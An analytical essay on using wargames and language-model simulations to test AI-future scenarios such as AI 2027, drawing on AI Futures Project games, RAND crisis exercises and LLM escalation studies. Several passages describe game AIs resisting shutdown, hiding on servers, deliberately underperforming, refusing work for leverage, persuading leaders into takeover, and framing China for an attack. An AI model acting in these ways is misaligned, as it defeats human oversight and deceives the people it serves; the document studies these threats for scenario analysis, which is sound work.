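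Most games end with someone developing superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. Some governments do so little that the leading company ends up with their power. The AI Futures Project doesn't publish counts of these outcomes, but the invasions are interesting because neither ending of *AI 2027* includes one. Players of Intelligence Rising also invaded Taiwan, under quite different rules, which makes it more likely that the incentive to invade is real.

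Agreement between the games and the forecast is weaker evidence, because some of the same people wrote the forecast, ran the exercises and decided what followed from each move. They could easily have carried the same assumptions into all three.

### Does following a role's incentives produce an equilibrium?

The AI Futures Project argues that its games yield scenarios roughly in equilibrium because each participant follows the incentives and goals of an assigned role. The argument has some merit, since a player who has only China to think about can spend the whole afternoon looking for China's best move, while an author writing for ten actors can forget what one of them wants.

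Yet players can all follow their incentives without reaching an equilibrium, because each responds to what it expects the others to do, and those expectations may be wrong. In the pause-or-race game with sanctions, each state does best to match the other's choice. Suppose State A pauses because it expects B to pause, while State B races because it expects A to race. Each has chosen the best response to what it expected, but A gets 0 when it could have had 1 by racing, and B gets 2 when it could have had 3 by pausing. Both have a profitable deviation, so the outcome is not an equilibrium.

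The instruction to be realistic can also conflict with the claim that a scenario is strategically stable. Someone who believes a real president would ignore AI until it was too late ought to play the president that way. This may be good forecasting, but that president is passing up better moves. A facilitator could at least ask the player to give a reason, as the project asks authors to do.

The facilitator also influences which strategies succeed. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had played one of the project's games for more than six hours, wanted accurate responses to creative strategies but felt that the results were limited by the game master's time "to make quick ad-hoc calls". If a facilitator usually rules that sabotage fails, players will stop trying it, and their choices may then be best responses only to the facilitator's beliefs about sabotage.

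Outsiders have trouble checking for this. When the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one interested reader asked for a write-up of the rules because the public summary contained so little about the mechanics.

A better test of the equilibrium claim would take a few minutes at the end of each game. The facilitator would reveal every secret move and ask each player what they would change if everyone else's plans stayed the same. Any change a player names is a possible profitable deviation, and the group could replay the game from that turn to see whether it works. The share of players who had no better move could then serve as one measure of "roughly in equilibrium." This test would still miss moves that nobody at the table thought of.

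### When the AI's player decides the game

Adler played the AI in a group of about a dozen. Other players represented the president, his chief of staff, and the entire AI safety ecosystem. His dice roll determined that the AI wasn't evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity. The AI became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AIs. Adler's position was much like that of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, except that he was free to resist being shut down.

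No person can play a superintelligence properly. Adler writes that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. If the humans win, they may have beaten only a clever human opponent. A facilitator can make up for this by ruling in the AI's favour, but the AI's success then depends on the facilitator's opinion of what a superintelligence could do.

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player recounts a game in Washington in which the AI went rogue so conspicuously that the players agreed to shut it down internationally and unplugged all the servers. Locking everything down took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the humans lost.

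The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would be at risk if a copy of Agent-4 escaped in the same way. But the players in Washington never acted out the AI's victory. They assessed their position at the end and largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by hacking, manipulating people or using some method they would never think of. Their loss therefore partly reflects a shared opinion about superintelligence. The player who described the game also notes that they had switched off every other AI that might have competed with the rogue one, which suggests they could have tried leaving some of them running.

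In other games, the AI gained power by refusing to work. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to start runaway self-improvement because they doubted they could control the superintelligences it would produce. Gatlen had written that Agent-4 might stall for this reason. In another game, the Trump administration took over the leading American company, and the company's AI stopped improving its own abilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In a third, an aligned AI deliberately underperformed whenever the Western players tried to draw out its abilities. This horrified them because they took it for a sign of misalignment, but the AI's player explained afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition.

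An AI gains from refusing only if no rival's AI does the work instead. If every AI has the same fear, they can all refuse. If Agent-4 stalled alone for long, it might lose its lead to an AI with different goals. One participant in the game with the Trump administration thought the AI's refusal was unrealistic, because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values. Players retell these stories because they are surprising or funny, so the stories show that refusal is possible but aren't evidence that it is common.

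### A pause led by Washington and a pause led by Beijing

One person took part in two of the project's games that together come close to an experiment. In the first, which resembled *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American government was far more competent and far more worried about an AI takeover than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause held, and the humans won easily.

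In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent actor instead. Its government considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players behaved as they expected their actors to behave in reality. China couldn't get a deal, and the AIs won easily.

| | China behaves as players expect | China is cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
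| **The United States behaves as players expect** | The usual game, which mostly ends with superintelligence | No deal; the AIs won easily |
| **The United States is cautious and competent** | The pause held; humans won easily | Neither game tested this |

The player attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China could expect to lose, so it would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal in the first game, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support China against the United States. In the second game, even if China put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and was ahead on safety, it had nothing to offer an American government that was winning and didn't fear a takeover.

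As an invented example, suppose American leaders believe that a race gives them an 80% chance of controlling the future, China a 10% chance and a hostile AI the remaining 10%. A safe deal to divide the future is then worth signing only if it gives America at least 80%. China, if it shares these estimates, gains from any deal that gives it more than 10%. Deals that give America between 80% and 90% would therefore suit both, but a Chinese government that finds American dominance unacceptable would reject them all. If American leaders instead put their own chance of winning at 35% and the chance of an AI takeover at 60%, they would gain from an equal split.

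On this account, the leader's fear of a takeover matters more than who makes the proposal. The two games can't separate the two effects, because the country that proposed the pause was also the one that was afraid. To isolate the effect of who proposes, the project would have to run the table's missing case, with two cautious governments, once with each side making the first offer.

Chance could also explain the results. If humans won half of all games whatever the setup, they would win the first game and lose the second a quarter of the time. The AI's goals may also have differed, since its player draws new ones for each game. In Optimal China, the AI sought power persistently but within some ethical limits. The American companies mainly tested for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they missed the problem.

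The player concluded that an AI can in effect take over by persuasion quite early in these games, before its persuasion is superhuman. Past a certain point, every leader needs AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs exploit any quarrel among the humans. Even an AI that follows its written rules and accepts correction can become dangerous if the people it influences rewrite the rules to suit its values. The player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones at the table. If they aren't, China's failure to get a deal might be less disastrous than the game suggests.

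Kokotajlo accepts that China's position was difficult but thinks its side could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early. He would like to replay the game to see whether China can win. The game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which gave China very little time. An earlier start would help, and so would a player willing to open with threats. Somebody in this game destroyed data centres with non-nuclear missiles, removing much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became more important, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained. A country able to do this kind of damage has something to bargain with, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue, and in the 2026 sequel to *AI 2027* such threats help bring about a settlement.

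Kokotajlo's objection also counts against the project's claim about equilibrium. If a bolder strategy would have served China better, then China's player had a profitable deviation and didn't take it.

The American-led game supports only a narrow part of Plan A, the claim that other countries would go along with a determined American president. The game assumed the president's determination, and it probably didn't test whether the deal would last. If it used the usual turns, it covered at most two years, while the sprint Davidson fears becomes most dangerous after a decade of adding chips.

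### A version about animal welfare

Organisers can also use the format to test a strategy that has little to do with who wins the race. In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, gathered 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw to find out whether their usual methods would still work under rapid AI progress. Before that, it had run the AI 2027 game unchanged to learn the mechanics, then written a new story and tried it out at another event.

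The Warsaw game had four rounds in three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, when China introduced an AI system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. Players played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and the media. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

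The advocates' campaigns mostly failed. Massive protests in several African regions hardly affected consumers, because the Chinese chicken was cheap and available. The American government banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, and some advocacy groups later lost their charitable status. Vegan employees at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, which worked until AGI made them replaceable and the government ordered the company to fire them. Alternative proteins did well in most other countries, but largely because governments facing war and rising prices wanted a secure food supply. Europe's regulators had one success, when China offered a cage-free version of its chicken to enter their market.

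In this run of the animal-welfare game, the United States tightened its controls on chip exports and China sped up its own chip production. The two countries agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. By the last turn, China was stockpiling food and the world seemed close to war. A participant observed that both runs of the game had ended with the great powers escalating and animals forgotten.

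These two endings are not independent evidence that a pause would fail. Both games grew out of an exercise about a race between the United States and China, and people who worked on animal welfare played the two governments. The organisers warn that the game was only as good as the players' ability to think like their characters, and say they would require more of the players' actions to concern animals if they ran it again. One participant added that the advocates arrived without a prepared strategy, so the game tested improvised campaigns more than the movement's best plans.

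If war overwhelms the effects of every campaign, the game can't distinguish a good campaign from a bad one. The AI Futures Project addresses this problem in a note on policies that aim only at a marginal improvement. It says that such a policy needn't change the ending of the author's main scenario, but that its supporters should find a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort the original story to reach it. For the animal movement, this might mean a game in which the facilitator plays both great powers and keeps them at peace. Advocates could then compare several campaigns under the same conditions, and separately estimate how likely the peace is to last.

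## Testing one government's choice in repeated crisis exercises

When every player can change course, each game reaches a different crisis. If Washington agrees to a pause in one game and refuses in the next, the cause may be the American player's goals or something China did earlier in the game. A narrower design removes this uncertainty by fixing the crisis. Different groups play the same decision-making body and receive the same briefing, and the organiser compares their recommendations.

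The comparison can test one step in a scenario, such as an American president's decision to strike a rival, but not whether the whole scenario is an equilibrium. Even for that one actor the test is incomplete, because the briefing covers only what the other actors have done so far, and the players have to guess how those actors would react.

### How RAND fixes the crisis

The American research organisation RAND uses this design in its "Day After AGI" exercises, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the committee on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The members discuss courses of action that their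 staffs have prepared, then recommend a response to the president. In the second and last turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the members choose again and reconsider their first response.

Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The results are therefore better evidence about what a secretary of state might advise than about any particular administration.

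Rich Girven of RAND reported 52 runs over about a year, using nine scenarios that included Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, so using the results to test a scenario goes beyond RAND's purpose for them.

One group's choice may be a fluke, so an exercise must be repeated many times to rule that out. If 70% of all such groups would choose a certain response, four groups would all choose it 24% of the time, and ten groups would all choose it only 3% of the time.

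### Would Washington strike a rival?

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. The committee considers shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states. A week later, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they don't communicate.

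RAND ran this scenario four times from spring 2025, with very different groups:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current or former government principals** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Current or former government staff** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| **Senior analysts** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Junior analysts** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. This mix makes the conclusions shared by all four groups more convincing, since officials and junior analysts reached them separately. But it is hard to tell whether the groups' disagreements came from the problem itself or from differences between the players.

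In the first turn, every group discussed who was most likely to be responsible, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. Players thought an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would quickly need China's help to lock down networks, and that help would be hard to get while mobilising against China.

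Invented numbers show how much depends on the committee's beliefs. Suppose that mobilising against China is worth 10 to the United States if China is guilty and −20 if it is innocent, while working with China is worth −10 if it is guilty and 10 if it is innocent. If p is the chance that China is guilty, mobilising is the better choice when

`10p − 20(1 − p) > −10p + 10(1 − p)`

which is true when p is above 60%. Evidence that lowered p from 70% to 50% would reverse the committee's advice, although its goals had stayed the same.

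A scenario in which America strikes China after an AI-enabled attack therefore has to show what American leaders know at that moment. If they are wrong, the author should explain the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff in which states deter one another from racing by threatening sabotage. It has a similar weakness, because a government that can't tell who sabotaged its data centre doesn't know whom to punish. Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a president might act before the evidence was available.

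A rogue AI could exploit this by making its attack look as if it came from China. The two countries might then mobilise against each other instead of shutting down networks together. An auditor should add this deception to the listed options of any AI that expects humans to try to switch it off.

Once the briefing named AI agents as the culprit, all four groups wanted to counterattack and to cooperate internationally, including with China. Their proposed counterattacks ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Their willingness to cooperate supports the part of the 2026 sequel to *AI 2027* in which rival governments negotiate because of dangerous AIs, though real governments might not be as sure of the cause as the committee was. The committee also had no channel to Beijing for such an emergency, and players asked for one to be set up beforehand.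 Many thought that by this stage an effective response might be nearly impossible.

The groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government knew which machines were at risk or could switch them off. A scenario in which the president orders a shutdown therefore assumes a capability that these players doubted they had. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

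Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a topic, but not what each group recommended to the president. For example, they report that all four groups wanted Chinese cooperation against the rogue AI, without saying how many would have mobilised against China in the first turn. A tally of final recommendations would make the exercises a much better test of scenarios.

### Would it take over a company or seek a deal?

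*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a crisis exercise closer to the race in *AI 2027*. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

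Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to help American companies. They also saw ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The published takeaways include building a framework for working with the companies, but don't mention nationalising one. That omission is only weak evidence against scenarios in which the US government takes over a lab, because the company in the exercise was asking for help and the government had little reason to use force. RAND could test nationalisation more directly by having the company refuse inspectors or announce that it would sell its system abroad.

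The committee also had to decide whether to believe the company and the Chinese timetable. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims and to judge quickly whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. How much time they thought they had depended on what they thought "AGI" meant. A scenario writer who has the president act on the day a company reaches AGI should explain how the president knows the company has reached it.

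Players disagreed most over how to deal with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The more strongly players believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that could destabilise relations with China. Some of these measures would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

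This split is a problem for an audit that gives the United States a single entry. The players had the same briefing and worked for the same imaginary president, yet they reached opposite conclusions because they held different beliefs about AI. Aschenbrenner's assumption that America will race and Plan A's assumption that it will offer a deal could both be right, depending on who advises the president. A scenario author should therefore establish what the advisers believe before the decision, and why those who disagree lose the argument. The AI Futures Project's games with a cautious America and a cautious China also suggest that beliefs affect the outcome, since the pause held only when the leading country feared an AI takeover.

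Two Moonshots doesn't show that an American offer would produce a treaty, because a committee can recommend an understanding with China without learning what China would demand in return.

### Restricting AI after a disaster

Scenarios often use a frightening accident to explain why governments finally restrict AI. RAND tested such a crisis in ten exercises with 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). In the exercises, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

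After the disaster, players' recommendations on restricting AI depended on whether they thought AI had transformed biological threats or merely amplified them, and on whether they expected restricting AI models to work better than pursuing the people who might misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which does not slow AI. An author who uses a pandemic to bring about an AI pause needs to explain why the government restricts AI rather than only improving its defences against disease.

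Governments may find it harder still to restrict an AI they have paid for. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the Day After format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded. Acting against its developer meant admitting a failure and undermining a strategic asset. The officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's account of its risks.

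In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and whose weights anyone could download. After that, the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was of little use. Officials in all three countries struggled with these problems. They also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

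The US government would be in a similar position in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, because if it later shut down the merged OpenBrain, the country would have no comparable project. This difficulty doesn't arise in the story because OpenBrain's next systems turn out to be trustworthy.

In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to two powerful American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), fears about Chinese access and a call from Amazon's chief executive had reportedly alarmed officials the week before. Nearly 150 security leaders then signed a letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. An exercise that begins with an orderly briefing leaves out calls like the one from Amazon's chief executive, so a scenario's author should consider who besides the committee could reach the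 president.

### An adversary that follows a script

RAND writes both turns in advance, so the committee's first recommendation can't change what happens next. In Robot Insurgency, a group that wants to disconnect every vulnerable network still learns a week later that the AI agents have spread around the world. A group that mobilises near Taiwan never finds out whether China backs down or attacks. The players may therefore agree on a response that would fail as soon as the other side reacted.

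A game with an active opponent can reveal such failures. In *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China against an American side defending military logistics. The agent first disrupted contractors the military depends on. When the American side kept trying to defend a broad range of targets, the agent attacked undefended software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, so that American planners could no longer trust their own information. A fixed script would have continued or changed the first attack regardless of how the American side defended.

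RAND could let the other side respond and still repeat the exercise. A second group, playing China's leaders, could receive one American committee's recommendation and choose a response. That response would become the next briefing for several new American committees, and the organiser could see whether the original recommendation still looked wise. This would take more people and time, and the organiser would also need to repeat the Chinese group's choice.

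The staffs' prepared options also make the results harder to interpret. If few players recommend a treaty, they may dislike the idea or may not have been offered it as an option. The crisis also varied slightly, because RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency and its courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. The comparison would be fairer if researchers asked each group for its own ideas before showing it any options, then recorded which members changed their minds.

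RAND plans further runs of Robot Insurgency with better-developed options, and may give some players a way to identify the attacker quickly or start them with better-protected infrastructure. If it changed only one of these at a time, it could measure how much each affects the response. Groups that could identify the attacker might, for example, be less likely to mobilise against China.

### Exercises inside AI companies

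AI companies first took part in published exercises at the government's invitation. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a joint exercise in June 2024 that simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. In May 2026, according to Breaking Defense (2026), executives from 14 technology companies joined a US Army exercise in which an enemy's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences.

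Companies now rehearse for crises too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it did not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

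The companies' planners assumed that the Democrats would gain strength in the November midterms and would move fast to shut down AI after such an event. They also expected the attempt to run into difficulties, because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and many capable models are already free to download. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress now, so that the companies can shape the laws that leaders turn to afterwards.

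Curi doesn't give the rules or results of these exercises, so we can't use them to estimate how often a company would resist a shutdown. But they show that companies are preparing their response to the government's response, a step that RAND's script leaves out. If a disaster leads straight to strict regulation in a scenario, the auditor should ask what the companies did in the months before the disaster, when they already expected both it and the regulation.

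## Language models as players

In RAND's exercises the rival follows a script, so the committee never learns how a thinking opponent would respond to its decisions. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play that opponent and every other role. They are available at any hour and can replay one crisis hundreds of times. Researchers have already had them play presidents, whole countries and the facilitator, but it is much less clear when their choices are evidence of what anyone else would choose.

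### How an automated game runs

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, free software that can run a game from preparation to debrief. The organiser writes a persona for each player, a short description of the player's role and goals. Each turn, the software sends the player's model this persona, a record of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" The model answers in ordinary prose, so it can attempt any action it can describe. Players can receive different records, which lets one side keep a project secret from the other.

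Another model then adjudicates by combining every player's plans into an account of what happens next. Adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its prompt makes it invent events that no player planned, such as riots. Its most common faults are repeating itself from turn to turn and inventing plans that players never had. Other automated games avoid these faults by having players choose from a menu of moves and using fixed rules to work out the results.

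The models' answers vary at random, so runs of the same game differ. An organiser can run the game many times, change one line of a prompt, and run it again. Hogan and Brennen did this with two invented countries that wanted the same province. A "dove" leader's persona put avoiding war above everything else, while a "hawk" persona put other goals first, even if that meant starting a war.

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
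|---|---|
| **Two doves** | 1 of 20 |
| **One dove, one hawk** | 4 of 20 |
| **Two hawks** | 14 of 20 |

Two hawks clearly fight more often than two doves, but the difference between the first two rows could easily be luck. Even if the personas made no difference, five wars in 40 runs would split four to one or more unevenly about a third of the time. The hawk persona also mentions starting a war, so the test mainly shows that the model followed its instructions.

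Some language models don't stick to the persona they are given. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports on games that the CIA developed with In-Q-Tel, where Snow Globe was built. In testing, a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomacy whatever its persona, and a larger model did so less. If a model playing a Chinese hardliner did this in a replay of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the treaty would look more stable than it is.

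### Escalation from the model or from the game

The first studies found that models were quick to escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. According to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the most escalatory model was the only one without training on human feedback. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

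Newer models can play much longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then publicly announced an action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice.

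Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. No model ever chose any of the eight available options for conceding something, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Players of Intelligence Rising also defected in the closing turns. Payne points out that the games with deadlines used different crises, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

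Payne's separation of announcements from actions would suit a test of Plan A. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake. At higher levels of conflict, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its treaty partners would therefore have learned little from its good record on small matters about what it would do in a crisis.

League and Dawson (2026), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but didn't get them at first. They had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely. They avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were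 used.

| | Players set their own goals | The game assigns a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Players describe their moves freely** | League and Dawson: no war | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
| **Players choose from a menu** | Neither study tested this | Payne: frequent tactical nuclear use |

League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure. They propose filling in the table with a few hundred runs, all using a single fixed version of one model.

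In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and very little has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

Both the personas and the choice of model could affect how a wargame turns out. In Snow Globe, giving the same model new personas raised the number of wars from one in 20 to 14 in 20. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared different models in the same game. Across 90 simulated conflicts, LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, against 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

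An organiser who tells the model playing the United States to win the AI race has already decided much of the result. It would be fairer to tell the model playing China what China's leaders are thought to value, such as staying in power, and let it work out whether that requires racing. Since nobody knows exactly what those leaders value, the organiser should try several descriptions of their values.

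### A model in place of a human leader

Panda and Reddie think that games between models are not really wargames, because a wargame studies how people make decisions under pressure and these games provide data only about models. They think it is a mistake to treat wargaming as a search for best responses.

But a test of strategic stability is partly such a search. If a model playing China finds a way to cheat that Plan A overlooks, an auditor can check on paper whether it would work, regardless of who thought of it. Panda and Reddie's objection applies much more strongly to the claim that China *would* cheat, or would do so in 60% of cases, because that claim requires evidence that the model chooses as Chinese leaders do.

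The best recent comparison of language models with people is discouraging. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of MBA students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about the Arctic. Each group played a country or organisation and in each round picked one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six.

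In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Picking actions at random from lists of that length would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the models did no better than chance in that round. A replay of an AI scenario would need many more than two rounds.

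These figures would be less damaging if two groups of students playing the same country also disagreed most of the time, but testing that would require several human groups to play each country. The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, so the same answer from several models is only weak confirmation.

Experts who played against a model were more impressed, with reservations. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an exercise at George Mason University in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés. The five turns covered about a day of a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés and outside experts on Russia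 found these moves coherent and recognisably Russian.

They also found the model too logical. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted out of proportion, as a leader who felt humiliated might. It also explained its choices poorly, tending to describe what a move achieved rather than why it was better than the alternatives. Wolfe attributes much of the caution to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of institutions instead of a regime under one man. The prompt may thus have made this model more cautious, much as League and Dawson's instruction to Red made theirs less so.

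In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that better prompts can fix this. A model has no grudge against the facilitator, and it draws on far more information than any official could remember. An organiser can write a grudge into a persona and leave facts out of a briefing. But to make a model imitate a forgetful president, the organiser would have to know what presidents forget, and Cohen points out that the pattern is unclear.

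League and Dawson suggest checking models against calculated equilibria, historical cases and human play. The organiser of a scenario test could begin with small games like the pause-or-race game, where the best responses are known. A model that can't find the profitable deviation there is unlikely to find one in Plan A. The organiser might then give models the briefing from one of RAND's crises. Human players split over whether to hinder China or seek an understanding with it, so a set of model players that always agreed would miss an important disagreement.

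Testing language models on history is harder than it looks, because their training data includes what happened. In League and Dawson's set of Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation on the board. Decisions that governments made after a model's training ended would be a better test, provided that the model can't look them up.

### A model in the role of the AI

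Steven Adler found that a human can't play a superintelligence properly. A language model can't either, but it shares some of a superintelligence's advantages. It can run just as many copies of itself, and it doesn't tire after four hours.

The organiser can use a language model as a player in two ways, though neither shows what goals a future system will have. One is to assign the model a goal, such as Agent-4's goal of keeping its own values, and test the humans' safeguards by seeing how well the model pursues that goal against them. The other is to assign no goal and see what that particular model does when the story gives it power.

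Resemblance to human choices is irrelevant here, so validation has to work differently. If the model is assigned a goal, the organiser could have weaker and then stronger models play the same role. If the humans' plan holds against the weaker models but fails against the stronger ones, its author can't assume it would hold against a superintelligence. To learn whether a model with no assigned goal behaves the same way outside the game, the organiser would need to compare its moves with what it does when it controls real software and has no sign that anyone is testing it.

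GPT-5.2 played in two different styles, which shows why one kind of game isn't enough. Someone who had watched only its open-ended games would have called it passive. Cohen cites an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as a reason to keep models out of human roles. But a model that might do such a thing is better suited to playing Agent-4.

In a third arrangement, the model advises a human player. League and Dawson expect people and AI to make future decisions together, in which case a game with only human players would leave out the AI's part in them. In the CIA's game, six people worked with GPT-4o assistants that had personas such as "Aggressor" and "Pacifist". The players used them often and were generally receptive to their recommendations. An organiser could secretly give some of these advisers a goal of their own and measure how much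 they influenced the players. This would help show whether real AIs could gain power by persuasion, as the AIs in the AI Futures Project's games did.

### No full AGI scenario yet

A limited search found no published study in which language models played through a full AGI scenario such as *AI 2027* or Plan A. The nearest example is a short exercise that Hogan and Brennen ran in Snow Globe, in which a single model responds to an accident involving AI and a series of random complications. The exercise takes less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a group of people, but it has no rival player, so it doesn't test strategic incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* gave models an abstract race with payoffs but no story.

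The Greenland sovereignty game is a better template, although it isn't about AI. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games, varying the framing between games. All eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future returned escalation almost to its usual level.

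The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of games. An outcome this rare would not appear in a series of 43 games, the number in the Intelligence Rising study, about 44% of the time. Only three of the eight models achieved it, chiefly DeepSeek V3.2, which followed a five-round plan that worked entirely through Denmark. An analyst who had used only one of the other five models might have concluded that no peaceful route existed. Anyone looking for deviations from Plan A should therefore use several models, even if agreement among them proves little.

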